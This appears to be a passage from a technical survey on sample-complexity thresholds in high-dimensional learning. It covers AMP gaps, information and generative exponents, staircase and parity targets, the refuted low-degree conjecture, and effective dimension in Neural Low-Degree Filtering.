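The threshold formula assumes that E[z | y] = 0 for every label, so that a label never reveals the sign of the projection. If this fails for some labels, a learner can replace each label by E[z | y] and use the plain averaging estimator. Its squared overlap is again ρ²/(ρ² + 1/α), now with ρ² = E[(E[z | y])²], so the overlap is positive for every α > 0.

For example, a positive label from a rectified linear neuron equals z, while a label of zero means that z is negative and averages −0.80. This gives ρ² = 0.82 and a squared overlap of 0.08 at α = 0.1.

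As with unlabeled data, a slight asymmetry removes the threshold, but the change can be hard to notice. If the label is (z + 0.1)² instead of z², then ρ² is about 0.02, and averaging gives a squared overlap of 0.008 at α = 0.4. This is an overlap of 0.09, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the 0.03 of a random guess at d = 1000.

### Where the ideal learner needs less data

Links without a weak-recovery threshold can still have a threshold for perfect recovery, and that threshold may be lower for an ideal learner than for a fast algorithm. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proved a formula for the smallest possible error when the learner knows the link function and the distribution of the coordinates of w. Physicists had derived special cases decades earlier with the replica method.

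The formula scores each possible squared overlap q by combining how common directions with that overlap are and how well they explain the labels. The ideal Bayesian learner reaches the q with the highest score. AMP starts near q = 0 and moves toward higher scores, so it stops at the first peak. For even links, the earlier threshold formula gives the α at which q = 0 stops being a peak. If a higher peak has formed at a larger q below that α, the ideal learner reaches it while AMP stays at q = 0.

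One example is the symmetric door, whose label is +1 if |z| is greater than 0.674 and −1 otherwise, which makes the two labels equally common. Suppose all the coordinates of w have the same size and only their signs are unknown. The learner must determine d signs, and each label provides at most one bit, so perfect recovery is impossible below α = 1. The ideal learner achieves it once α exceeds 1. For AMP, c(y) is 0.857 for one label and −0.857 for the other, so the threshold is 1/0.857² = 1.36. When α is between 1 and 1.36, the data determine w almost completely, but AMP does no better than a random guess.

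Barbier and colleagues evaluated their formula numerically for several links:

| Link | Coordinates of w | AMP beats chance above | Perfect recovery possible above | AMP recovers w perfectly above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Random signs, equal size | 0 | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Rectified linear | 20% nonzero, Gaussian | 0 | 0.40 | 0.589 |
| Absolute value | All Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.128 |
| Absolute value | 50% nonzero, Gaussian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
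| Symmetric door | Random signs, equal size | 1.36 | 1 | 1.566 |

The absolute-value link is equivalent to noiseless phase retrieval, since |z| and z² contain the same information. The ideal learner doesn't need the signs of the projections, because it could try every assignment of signs to the n labels and solve a linear problem for each, and only the correct assignment would fit. It can therefore recover w perfectly once α exceeds the fraction of nonzero coordinates, just as it could with the signs. AMP, however, cannot beat chance below α = 1/2, no matter how sparse w is. If 1% of the coordinates are nonzero, the gap between the two thresholds runs from α = 0.01 to at least 0.5.

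For the rectified linear link, about half the labels are zero, which shows only that z was negative for those examples. These examples do not lower the ideal learner's threshold, which is exactly twice the threshold for a linear link, but they do lower AMP's threshold compared with using only the positive labels.

Some models have no gap. With a sign link and sparse Gaussian coordinates, the optimal error falls smoothly as α grows, and AMP achieves it at every α.

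General-purpose methods can need far more data than AMP, which is tuned to the known link. For the absolute-value link with half the coordinates nonzero, PhaseMax, a standard convex method, needed about four times as many samples as the information-theoretic minimum. For the symmetric door link, a neural network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, from a much larger training set. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm beats AMP inside the gap, but call this an open problem.

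The gap can even be infinite at this scale. Mondelli and Montanari constructed a two-valued label whose probabilities depend on z, choosing the constants so that c(y) = 0 for both values. Every weighting of the second moments then fails at any finite α, although the information-theoretic threshold is finite. Such links require careful tuning and are among the targets whose algorithmic thresholds grow faster than d.

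### Noise widens the gap

Ordinary even links can also have large gaps when the labels are very noisy. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, study labels of the form

y = √λ·g(z) + ξ

where g is even, ξ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and λ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Their noise sensitivity exponent β* is the smallest positive whole number β for which

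E[g(z)^β · (z² − 1)] ≠ 0

As λ approaches zero, the algorithmic threshold grows in proportion to 1/λ^β*, while the information-theoretic threshold grows only as 1/λ. Here β* is the lowest power of the link function that correlates with the squared projection.

The exponent comes from expanding the threshold formula for weak signals. When λ is small, the likelihood of a label is a series in powers of √λ·g(z), so c(y) is a series whose k-th term is proportional to λ^(k/2)·E[g(z)^k·(z² − 1)]. All the terms before k = β* vanish. Squaring the first surviving term and averaging over the labels gives

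α ≈ β*! / (μ²·λ^β*), where μ = E[g(z)^β*·(z² − 1)]

If β* = 1, a learner can use the noisy label itself as the weight. If β* = 2, the label has no correlation with z², so the learner has to use the square of the label instead. The signal then enters the weight at order λ instead of √λ, which makes its effect much harder to detect above the noise.

Two Hermite polynomials, scaled to variance 1, show the difference. For g = He₂/√2, which is phase retrieval up to a shift and scale, β* = 1 and the algorithmic and information-theoretic thresholds are both close to 1/(2λ). For g = He₄/√24, β* = 2 and the algorithmic threshold is about 1/(32λ²), while maximizing the weak-signal form of the Bayesian score gives an information-theoretic threshold near 2/λ.

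| λ | He₂: both thresholds | He₄: information-theoretic | He₄: algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 2000 | 31,000 |
| 0.0001 | 5000 | 20,000 | 3.1 million |

The information-theoretic threshold is less sensitive to noise because the ideal learner can compare complete candidate directions. For a candidate close to w, each label provides evidence proportional to λ regardless of the link's degree, so about 1/λ labels per dimension are enough. For the degree-4 link, the ideal learner's squared overlap jumps from zero to about 0.8 at the threshold. AMP, by contrast, must start near zero overlap, where a degree-4 link provides extremely weak evidence.

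The exponent is 1 for any even link with a degree-2 Hermite component. Most other even links have exponent 2, including every even polynomial of degree below 20 without that component. Defilippis and colleagues constructed links with exponents 3 and 4, but these need careful tuning.

An exponent of 2 also requires the degree-2 component to cancel exactly, since any such component, however small, restores an exponent of 1. Suppose 1% of the link's variance comes from He₂ and the rest from He₄. For very small λ, the algorithmic threshold is then about 50/λ. As noise is added, the gap levels off at a factor of about 25, which is still large.

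Other hidden features can have the same effect as noise. In a committee machine, the label is 1/√K times the sum of K copies of the link function, each applied to a different hidden direction. For any one direction, the other K − 1 terms act like Gaussian noise, and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1/K. For even links, Defilippis and colleagues proved that the algorithmic threshold grows as K^β* when K is large. Their statistical-physics calculation gives a threshold of order K for the ideal learner.

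If the link is not even, AMP can usually find the average of the hidden directions at any α > 0, but telling the individual directions apart takes more data. For β* = 1, this becomes possible at α of order K. For larger exponents, the calculation indicates that AMP cannot separate the directions when α is much smaller than K^(3/2). It is not known whether the true threshold again grows as K^β*.

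## Targets whose thresholds grow faster than the dimension

Most of the links considered so far need a fixed number of samples per dimension, even if that number is large. For other targets, that number grows as a power of the dimension d. The power depends on the lowest degree at which the labels carry information about the hidden direction, and on how the training method uses the labels.

### The gradient near a random start

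A single-neuron network outputs σ(v·x), where σ is an activation function and v is a weight vector of length 1. Training rotates v to increase the average product of the output and the label. If m is the cosine between v and w, then for Gaussian inputs the average of Heⱼ(w·x)·Heₖ(v·x) is k!·mᵏ when j = k and zero otherwise. A degree-k piece of the link therefore adds a term proportional to mᵏ to the objective if σ also has a degree-k piece. The pull toward w is the derivative of this term with respect to m, which is proportional to mᵏ⁻¹.

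A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, so the degree-k part of the link contributes a term of order d^(−(k−1)/2) to the early gradient. At d = 1000, this order is 1 for k = 1, 0.03 for k = 2, 0.001 for k = 3 and 0.00003 for k = 4, so the lowest degree present in the link dominates. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) named this degree the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. It is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of g(z)·Heₖ(z) is not zero. The information exponent is 2 for z² and 3 for He₃, but it is 1 for z³ because z³ = He₃(z) + 3z.

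### The cost of one-pass training

In one-pass stochastic gradient descent, the learner takes one small step per example and then discards the example. Leaving out constants and random fluctuations, a step of size γ changes the overlap from m to

m + γ·mᵏ⁻¹ − γ²·d·m

The last term is a cost of noise. An input has a squared length of about d, so each step adds a random vector of squared length about γ²d to v, and rescaling v to length 1 shrinks the overlap by a similar fraction. At the start, growth outweighs shrinkage only if γ is below mᵏ⁻²/d, which is d^(−k/2) for k ≥ 2. With the largest allowed step, the overlap doubles after about

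1/(γ·mᵏ⁻²) = d^(k/2) · d^((k−2)/2) = dᵏ⁻¹

steps. For k = 2, every doubling takes about d steps and training needs about log d of them. For k = 3, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first few account for most of the cost. The total is then about dᵏ⁻¹ samples for k ≥ 3. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that this many are both necessary and sufficient for one-pass training, up to logarithmic factors.

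The overlap stays near zero for most of this time. Suppose that k = 3, d = 1000 and training takes T steps to reach an overlap of 0.9. By the growth equation, the overlap rises from 0.03 to only 0.06 in the first half of training. It reaches 0.24 at 0.9T, then climbs to 0.9 in the last tenth. For k = 4, the first tenfold increase takes 99% of the time. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, except in the simplest tasks, almost all the data is used in this initial search, after which the overlap rises rapidly along a nearly deterministic path. The rise begins because the learner has accumulated enough overlap to make the gradient useful, not because the data changes.

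A learner can succeed with fewer samples if it already knows an s-dimensional subspace containing w and starts inside it. Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that about d^(k/2)·s^((k−2)/2) samples then suffice. For k = 3, d = 1000 and s = 100, this is about 320,000 samples instead of a million.

### Transforming the label

The squared loss uses the label only through products of y with functions of x. Replacing y with some function T(y) before learning may lower the information exponent. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any such transformation can reach. Equivalently, it is the smallest k for which E[Heₖ(z) | y], the average of Heₖ(z) among examples with label y, is nonzero for some labels.

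As the previous section explained, averaging works at any α > 0 when the generative exponent k* is 1, and spectral methods work above a fixed α when it is 2. Damian and colleagues show that when k* is larger than 2, an efficient method succeeds with about d^(k*/2) samples. With unlimited computing time, order d samples are enough for every k*.

At d = 1000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are:

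| Exponent | One-pass training, by information exponent | Efficient method, by generative exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 2 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 32,000 |
| 4 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 32 million |

A link's information exponent can be much larger than its generative exponent. He₃ has information exponent 3, so one-pass training needs about a million samples at d = 1000. But its generative exponent is 1, and averaging that uses only the signs of labels beyond ±2, as in the first section, gives ρ² = 0.26 and reaches a squared overlap of 0.5 at about 3900 samples, including the discarded ones. The generative exponent is 1 for every Hermite polynomial of odd degree and 2 for every one of even degree, so their difficulty does not keep growing with the degree.

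Random labels can make the difference infinite. Suppose y = z·ξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The label then has mean zero for every z, so every Hermite coefficient is zero and the information exponent is infinite. Squaring the label gives a noisy phase retrieval problem, which has exponent 2.

### Links that no transformation makes easy

The generative exponent of a polynomial link never exceeds 2, but Damian and colleagues give z²·exp(−z²) as a simple link with generative exponent 4. This link rises from zero at z = 0 to a peak at z² = 1 and then falls, so each label below the peak comes from two values of z², one on each side of 1. Given the label, the probabilities of these values are inversely proportional to their distances from 1, so z² averages exactly 1 for every label. For example, z² = 0.25 and z² = 2.59 produce the same label, with probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32. A learner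 looking for excess variance among examples with similar labels would therefore find none. Odd degrees also give no signal because the link is even, so the first signal appears at degree 4.

The efficient method for this link uses another weighted covariance matrix. It averages xxᵀ with weights close to T(y)·(‖x‖² − d), where T(y) = E[He₄(z) | y] and ‖x‖² is the squared length of the input. One of the d terms in ‖x‖² is z², so the weighted variance along w involves z⁴ and captures the degree-4 signal. The other terms add noise of size √(2d), which raises the number of samples needed from order d to order d². Damian and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of this matrix follow the spiked Wigner formulas, including the BBP transition, and they confirm the predicted overlap in simulations at d = 4096. For this link, their formula puts the transition at roughly 0.4·d² samples. The information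 exponent is also 4, so one-pass training on the original labels needs order d³ samples.

Such links require exact tuning. With z²·exp(−1.1z²), the largest labels come from examples where z² is close to 0.91, so these examples have less variance than average along w. This lowers the generative exponent to 2 and the required sample size to order d, with a large constant. The two-valued label that Mondelli and Montanari built to make spectral methods fail also has generative exponent 4. Damian and colleagues proved that smooth links exist for every generative exponent, and computed examples up to 8 by solving a differential equation that maintains the required cancellations as the label value changes. Adding Gaussian noise to the label doesn't change the exponent, so it doesn't by itself make these links easier to learn.

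### How ordinary training escapes the information exponent

A network can benefit from the generative exponent without an explicit label transformation by taking two gradient steps on the same example. The first step, of size η, shifts the projection v·x by about ηd·y·σ′(v·x), because the squared length of x is about d. The second gradient evaluates σ′ at the shifted projection, so it depends nonlinearly on y, and expanding it in powers of ηd gives terms in y², y³ and so on. For He₃, the squared label has information exponent 2 and the cubed label has exponent 1. Tsiolis and colleagues credit earlier papers with showing that two passes over each example can learn any polynomial link with order d samples, up to logarithms.

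Changing the loss can have a similar effect. The gradient of the squared loss depends linearly on the label y, whereas the gradient of the absolute error depends on the sign of the error, a nonlinear function of y.

Reuse helps only if the first step is large enough. Tsiolis and colleagues prove this for two-step updates in general, and illustrate it with a method that updates the output weight of a neuron and then its input weights using the same example. The update contains the usual term in y plus a term in y² multiplied by η, the learning rate of the output weight. For He₃, the number of samples needed is about

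the smaller of d² and d/η²

The two are equal at η = 1/√d, which is about 0.03 at d = 1000. Below that value, the method needs a million samples regardless of η. It needs about 100,000 samples at η = 0.1 and on the order of d at η = 1. In simulations with d = 50, the required sample size was flat up to a critical learning rate and then fell as 1/η².

This result offers an explanation for why the best proven sample sizes for gradient flow still depend on the information exponent, even though gradient flow continually reuses the full training set. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and with tiny steps the terms in y² and y³ that would help become negligible. The proven sizes are only upper limits, so gradient flow may need less data.

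### Several directions: learning one exposes the next

With several hidden directions, the difficulty depends on the order in which a learner can find them. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ be projections onto three perpendicular directions. If the label is their product z₁z₂z₃, its lowest Hermite piece has degree 3, and one-pass training needs about d² samples. Now suppose the label is

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃

The first term gives a linear signal for the first direction. Once the learner knows z₁, it can multiply the label by z₁. This turns the second term, z₁z₂, into z₁²z₂, which gives a linear signal for the second direction. The learner can then find the third direction in the same way. Theorists call such a target a staircase.

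Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz introduced leap complexity to measure the hardest step in this process. *The Generative Leap* (2025) defines it recursively for Gaussian inputs, starting with no known directions. Each step finds the lowest degree at which the label carries a signal about the unknown directions, given the known ones, and adds the directions revealed at that degree to the known set. The leap is the largest degree needed at any step, so it is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the plain product. In training, each step can produce a plateau, followed by a drop in error as the network learns the next direction.

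The generative leap lets the learner transform the label together with the known projections at every step, and it is never larger than the original leap. For the product z₁z₂z₃ it is 2, because examples with large squared labels have excess variance along all three directions. If the label is only the sign of z₁z₂z₃, transforming it doesn't help, because any function of a two-valued label is a constant plus a multiple of the label. The generative leap is then 3, and an efficient algorithm needs about d^(3/2) samples, or about 32,000 at d = 1000. This target is a three-way parity that requires no delicate tuning, so high exponents arise much more naturally with several directions than with one.

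Parity also shows how much an easier term in the label can help. If the label is z₁ plus the sign of z₁z₂z₃, the learner finds the first direction by averaging. It can then subtract z₁ and multiply by the sign of z₁, which leaves the sign of z₂z₃, a degree-2 signal. The required sample size therefore drops to order d.

The lowest degree doesn't always determine how many samples are needed in total. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (Ren and Lee, 2025) studies a label that sums the same link over P perpendicular directions. If the link is He₂, the label depends only on the length of the input's projection onto the P-dimensional subspace, so no method can find the individual directions. Adding a term of degree L > 2 makes them identifiable. One-pass training first finds the subspace through the degree-2 term. During this stage, each neuron stays slightly more aligned with one direction,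 as it was at initialization, and the degree-L term then strengthens that alignment.

Learning takes about d·P^(L−1) samples in total, because the second search takes place mostly within P dimensions. Without the degree-2 piece, the corresponding bound is P·d^(L−1). For P = 10, L = 4 and d = 1000, the two sample counts are a million and ten billion. The information and generative exponents are both 2 whenever the lowest-degree piece of an even link has degree 2, so neither determines how many samples are needed to learn the individual directions.

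### What the lower bounds prove

Damian and colleagues prove that d^(k*/2) samples are necessary for two classes of method. One class is statistical-query methods, which use only averages of chosen functions of x and y, with errors about as large as n samples would cause, rather than individual examples. Two randomly chosen directions have a cosine of about 1/√d. One measure of how much their data distributions overlap beyond chance is proportional to the cosine to the power k*, or about d^(−k*/2). Until n reaches d^(k*/2), the errors can hide this excess overlap from any polynomial number of queries.

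The other class consists of low-degree polynomials, and the task is to distinguish the real data from data whose labels are independent of the inputs. Polynomials whose degree in the inputs is about (log d)² fail at this when n is smaller than d^(k*/2) by a factor of a power of d. Higher degrees need somewhat less data, with a bound of about d^(k*/2)/D^(k*/2−1) for degree D, but evaluating a general polynomial of that degree takes time of order d^D. A learner that uses far more computation can therefore lower the threshold, which makes it less sharp than an information-theoretic one. Finding the direction is at least as hard as detecting that it exists, so the bound also applies to recovery.

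Neither class includes every fast algorithm. If the link is periodic, such as a cosine, a noiseless label determines the projection w·x up to its sign and an integer number of periods. Lattice basis reduction, a fast method for finding short integer combinations of vectors, can solve for the unknown integer in each example. Damian and colleagues cite lattice algorithms that beat the statistical-query bound for certain periodic links, and lattice methods that reach the information-theoretic threshold in noiseless phase retrieval.

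These methods rely on exact arithmetic relations between examples, and even a vanishing amount of random noise makes them fail. With noise, some periodic links may be impossible to learn efficiently from any number of samples, though this result rests on a cryptographic assumption. The lower bounds are therefore most informative when labels are noisy, as they are in most real data.

### The low-degree conjecture

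To extend the lower bound to all polynomial-time algorithms, Damian and colleagues assume the low-degree conjecture, which Samuel Hopkins formulated in 2018. It is about distinguishing random graphs on N vertices that contain a hidden structure from graphs whose edges are independent coin flips. It applies when the hidden structure does not depend on how the vertices are numbered and some fixed fraction of the edges has been replaced with fresh coin flips. The conjecture is that if polynomials of degree slightly above log N cannot distinguish the two kinds of graph, no polynomial-time test can.

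The low-degree conjecture is false. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) refuted the original version by exploiting a loophole in its definition of noise, and showed how to close it. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) then gave a symmetric, noisy problem where polynomials of degree up to a power of N fail, but an algorithm succeeds in time N^O(log N). That is slower than polynomial time but much faster than the conjecture allows when polynomials of such high degree fail.

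*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version of the low-degree conjecture. In Mao's graphs, each vertex has a hidden point, and a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 2 determines the edges. Any small set of edges has exactly the same distribution as independent coin flips. To distinguish such a graph from a random one, Mao's test picks about log N anchor vertices and √N others. For each of the others, it lists the 0/1 values of the edges to the anchors, along with products of several of these values. It then checks whether the lists are linearly dependent modulo 2. In a random graph, they are almost always independent. In the structured graph, the products are still low-degree polynomials of the hidden point, so the lists occupy a space too small for independence. At a low enough noise rate, enough vertices keep all their anchor edges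 unchanged to preserve the dependence. The test runs in time proportional to N², the size of the graph.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) describes another noisy problem that a polynomial-time algorithm solves even though low-degree predictions suggest exponential hardness, but that problem lacks the symmetry the conjecture requires. Other results support restricted forms of the conjecture. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) proves one for distributions over binary strings that stay the same under any reordering of the bits. If low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish such a distribution from coin flips, then no test can once noise is added. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves a similar special case.

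No AI-produced proof appears to have settled how the low-degree conjecture should be corrected. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, but none of their titles mentions the conjecture. The closest result in subject is a lower bound on the memory and samples needed for noiseless Gaussian regression.

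For single-index models, the proofs that statistical-query and low-degree methods fail below d^(k*/2) still hold, because they don't depend on the conjecture. However, there is no longer a general justification for concluding from them that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds. The 2026 counterexamples use codes and arithmetic modulo 2, which have no obvious counterpart in a noisy Gaussian model, so researchers continue to use the conjecture. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026), which appeared after Mao's refutation, treats the conjecture as a heuristic for natural problems and low-degree failure as convincing evidence of hardness.

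### Inputs that are symmetric but not Gaussian

The exponents above depend on Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to any input distribution that is unchanged by rotation. It separates each input into its length and direction, and replaces Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, which are polynomials of the direction sorted by degree. The results assume enough label noise to exclude lattice methods.

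Let s_ℓ be the strength of the label's degree-ℓ signal about w, given the input's length. It is at most 1 and may shrink as d grows. Learning from degree ℓ takes about d^(ℓ/2)/s_ℓ samples, and never fewer than order d. The running time is at least about d^ℓ/s_ℓ. The learner can use whichever degree needs the fewest samples or the least time, so a weak signal at a low degree may be more useful than a strong one at a high degree.

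For a Gaussian link with generative exponent 4, the degree-4 signal has strength of order 1 and the degree-2 signal has strength of order 1/d. Both require about d² samples, but using the degree-2 signal takes time d³ instead of d⁴. The degree-2 signal exists because the relationship between the label and the direction varies with the input's length, and the covariance method uses this variation through the weights ‖x‖² − d. The length alone contains no information about w, and in high dimensions it varies little relative to its average of about √d.

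Many practitioners rescale every input to length 1 before training, which removes the information in its length. For generative exponent 4, the number of samples needed stays at about d², but the running time rises from d³ to d⁴, or from a billion to a trillion operations at d = 1000. Joshi and colleagues also found that one-pass gradient descent behaves almost identically with and without the rescaling. It makes no use of the length, which explains why it is slower than the best method.

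Outside the Gaussian case, the degree that needs the fewest samples can differ from the one that needs the least time. Joshi and colleagues constructed a mixture of two models in which one method uses about d⁵ samples and d¹⁰ time, while another uses d⁶ samples and d⁸ time. Their lower bounds suggest that no single method achieves both the smaller sample size and the shorter running time. For such a target, the algorithmic threshold depends on the running time allowed, even among polynomial-time methods.

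## Effective dimension and the sample size at which a feature appears

The sample sizes in the previous sections are multiples or powers of the input dimension d. Using d works there because the inputs vary equally in every direction, so every coordinate adds the same amount of noise to the search. With real data, d can be too small or too large. It is too small if the learner searches over nonlinear functions of the input, since 1000 coordinates have about 500,000 distinct quadratic combinations and 167 million cubic ones. It is too large if the data vary mostly in a few directions, as photographs do because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. Directions with little variance add little noise, so a better count would give them less weight.

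### Counting directions at a chosen resolution

Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the features, in decreasing order. The effective dimension at resolution r is

D(r) = Σ λⱼ / (λⱼ + r)

A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its variance is much larger than r, exactly 1/2 if its variance equals r, and almost nothing if its variance is much smaller.

Zhang (2002), in *Effective Dimension and Generalization of Kernel Learning*, introduced effective dimension to explain how kernel methods can learn at all. Kernel regression fits the label with a weighted sum of fixed, possibly infinitely many, nonlinear features. To avoid fitting noise, it adds a penalty of r times the squared length of the coefficient vector. The penalty shrinks the fitted coefficient along each eigenvector by the factor λ/(λ + r), so D(r) is the effective number of coefficients in the fit.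 Label noise causes a prediction error proportional to d/n in ordinary least squares with d coefficients. *Beyond Tikhonov* (2021) explains that the corresponding error in kernel regression is proportional to D(r)/n.

The following table compares 1000 equal eigenvalues with an infinite list that falls as 1/j².

| Resolution r | D(r), 1000 eigenvalues of 1 | D(r), eigenvalues 1/j² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.08 |
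| 0.01 | 990 | 15.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1000 | 157 |

In the second case, a resolution a hundred times finer reveals about ten times as many directions. More generally, a lemma in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) shows that if the eigenvalues fall as j^(−2a), with a ≥ 1, then D(r) is at most a constant times r^(−1/(2a)).

The true eigenvalues of real data are unknown, but the sample eigenvalues give a usable estimate of D(r). *Adaptivity for Regularized Kernel Methods by Lepskii's Principle* (2018) proves that this estimate is within a factor of 25 of the true value (counting any value below 1 as 1) once n·r is large enough, which for 95% confidence means above about 77.

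### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Researchers use effective dimension to measure prediction error in kernel regression, where the features are fixed. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) use it in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* to predict when a network finds a new feature. They study Neural LoFi, a simplified substitute for training that builds a network one layer at a time without backpropagation.

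Write h for the list of feature values that the current layers compute from an input. At the start, h is the input itself. The labels are centred, so that they average to zero. For each new layer, the algorithm does the following:

1. It averages y·h over the examples, which gives the direction with the strongest linear signal.
2. It averages the matrix y·hhᵀ over the examples and keeps the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values.
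3. It projects h onto these directions and discards the rest.
4. It passes the projections through a layer of random, untrained neurons, whose outputs become the new h.

After the last layer, it fits the label with a linear function of h.

The matrix in the second step is the weighted covariance matrix used for phase retrieval, with the label as the weight. If animals have the label +1 and vehicles −1, the eigenvalue along a direction v is the average of y·(v·h)². It is positive if the feature v·h has larger squared values for animals, and negative if they are larger for vehicles. Without centring the labels, a direction that varied strongly in both classes would have a large eigenvalue without being informative.

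The method comes from an approximation to gradient descent. The approximation assumes that all the weights start small, with each layer's weights much smaller than those of the layer before. The network's output is then close to zero, so the error that drives training is nearly equal to the label. Expanding the activation function around zero gives an update for each neuron with two main terms. One pushes the neuron's weight vector w toward the average of y·h, and the other adds a multiple of the label-weighted matrix times w. If the second term acts for long enough, it amplifies the components of w along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Its coefficient is positive for some neurons and negative for others, so the algorithm ranks eigenvalues by absolute value.

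The proof covers only a short period, during which each weight vector moves by about its own initial length. In that time, the matrix term changes the vector by much less, whereas selecting the top eigenvectors would require many-fold amplification. The step from the proven update to the algorithm is therefore an extrapolation, which Dandi and colleagues present as a hypothesis. The proof also assumes a smooth activation function, while the main experiments use rectified linear neurons. For an odd activation function such as tanh, the coefficient of the matrix term is zero.

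Some experiments support the hypothesis for early training. Dandi and colleagues found that Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent at distinguishing animals from vehicles when there were few images or few training steps, but gradient descent did better with more training. They also trained a four-layer network one layer at a time and tracked the eight strongest directions in each weight matrix. The layer in training became more aligned with the corresponding Neural LoFi features, while the layers already trained stayed roughly the same. This layer-by-layer pattern disappeared when all layers trained together.

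### Signal, noise floor and sample size

Suppose the algorithm has already found some directions. Let ρ be the largest absolute value of E[y·(v·h)²] among the remaining directions v of length 1, where E is the average over all possible examples. Then ρ is the signal of the best remaining feature, and it replaces the linear signal strength from the first section.

The learner has only a sample average, which differs from the true average for every v. This error would be small for one direction chosen in advance, but the learner picks the direction with the largest sample average, so the relevant quantity is the largest error over all candidates, called the noise floor τ(n). When ρ is far below τ(n), the top eigenvector mostly fits chance patterns in the sample. When ρ is far above τ(n), the top eigenvector must point close to the true feature, provided no other feature is almost equally strong.

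Dandi and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the noise floor is at most

r·√(D(r)/n)

They compute D(r) from the covariance that remains after removing the directions already found, and choose r to maximize r·√D(r), with r no larger than the top remaining eigenvalue. Setting the bound equal to ρ gives the sample size at which the feature should appear:

n ≈ r²D(r)/ρ²

The maximization is unnecessary. Each term of r²D(r) has the form r²λ/(λ + r), which increases with r, so the maximum is always at the top eigenvalue, λ₁. D(λ₁) is between half the effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest) and the full effective rank. The sample size is therefore roughly the top variance times the total variance, divided by ρ².

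### Two spectra

This example uses a feature with ρ = 0.1 and ignores constants and logarithms. If there are 1000 eigenvalues equal to 1, then r = 1 and r²D(r) = 500, so the predicted sample size is 50,000. If the eigenvalues instead fall as 1/j², then r is still 1 but r²D(r) is about 1.08, so the predicted sample size is about 108, however many coordinates there are.

A steep spectrum helps only if the feature lies in a direction of high variance. With labels of ±1, a feature's signal cannot exceed its variance. In the 1/j² case, the tenth direction has variance 0.01. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and the variance in this direction is 0.015 for one and 0.005 for the other. The variances differ by a factor of three, but ρ is only 0.005, and the predicted sample size is 43,000. It is this large because noise from the first few directions overwhelms the signal in the tenth.

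Rescaling the features can reduce this problem. Dandi and colleagues describe partial whitening, which divides each direction by √(λ + r) for a chosen r. A direction's variance becomes λ/(λ + r), which is close to 1 when λ is well above r and small when λ is far below it. These new variances sum to D(r), so the choice of r matters here. With r = 0.01, the criterion predicts about 170 examples for the feature in the tenth direction instead of 43,000. If the original feature with ρ = 0.1 lies along the first direction, its prediction rises from 108 to about 1100. These figures exclude the data needed to estimate the covariance, which can be unlabeled.

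Removing a strong direction also lowers the noise floor for later features. In the 1/j² case, removing the first direction reduces the top eigenvalue from 1 to 0.25 and r²D(r) from 1.08 to 0.12.

Adding neurons doesn't have to raise the effective dimension. In some of the image experiments, each layer had 5000 or 10,000 random neurons, more than the 3072 numbers in an image. As a layer widens, it has more coordinates, but its covariance spectrum approaches a fixed limit. Dandi and colleagues prove that the selected features also converge as the width grows, if their eigenvalues are well separated from the others. In their experiments, the test error fell toward the value for infinitely wide layers.

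### Where the noise bound comes from

The first step of the proof covers only candidates whose variance is at most r. Because the labels are bounded, a standard argument can replace them with random signs, which loosens the bound by a constant factor. The problem is then to find how large the average of ±(v·h)² can get with these random signs.

Each candidate has a coefficient vector of limited length and a limited variance, so its coefficients lie in the intersection of a ball and an ellipsoid. A single ellipsoid approximates this region to within a factor of √2. Rescaling that ellipsoid into a ball gives direction j the variance min(λⱼ, r), and the worst error over all candidates becomes, up to a constant, the largest absolute eigenvalue of one random matrix. Effective dimension enters the proof because the sum of these capped variances lies between r·D(r) and 2r·D(r).

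To bound that eigenvalue, the proof assumes that the features do not have very heavy tails. The average fourth power of any combination of the eigenfunctions must be at most a constant, H⁴, times the square of its average second power. A concentration inequality for random matrices then gives a noise floor of H²·r·√(D(r)/n), up to logarithms. Finally, the proof takes the largest value over all permitted r.

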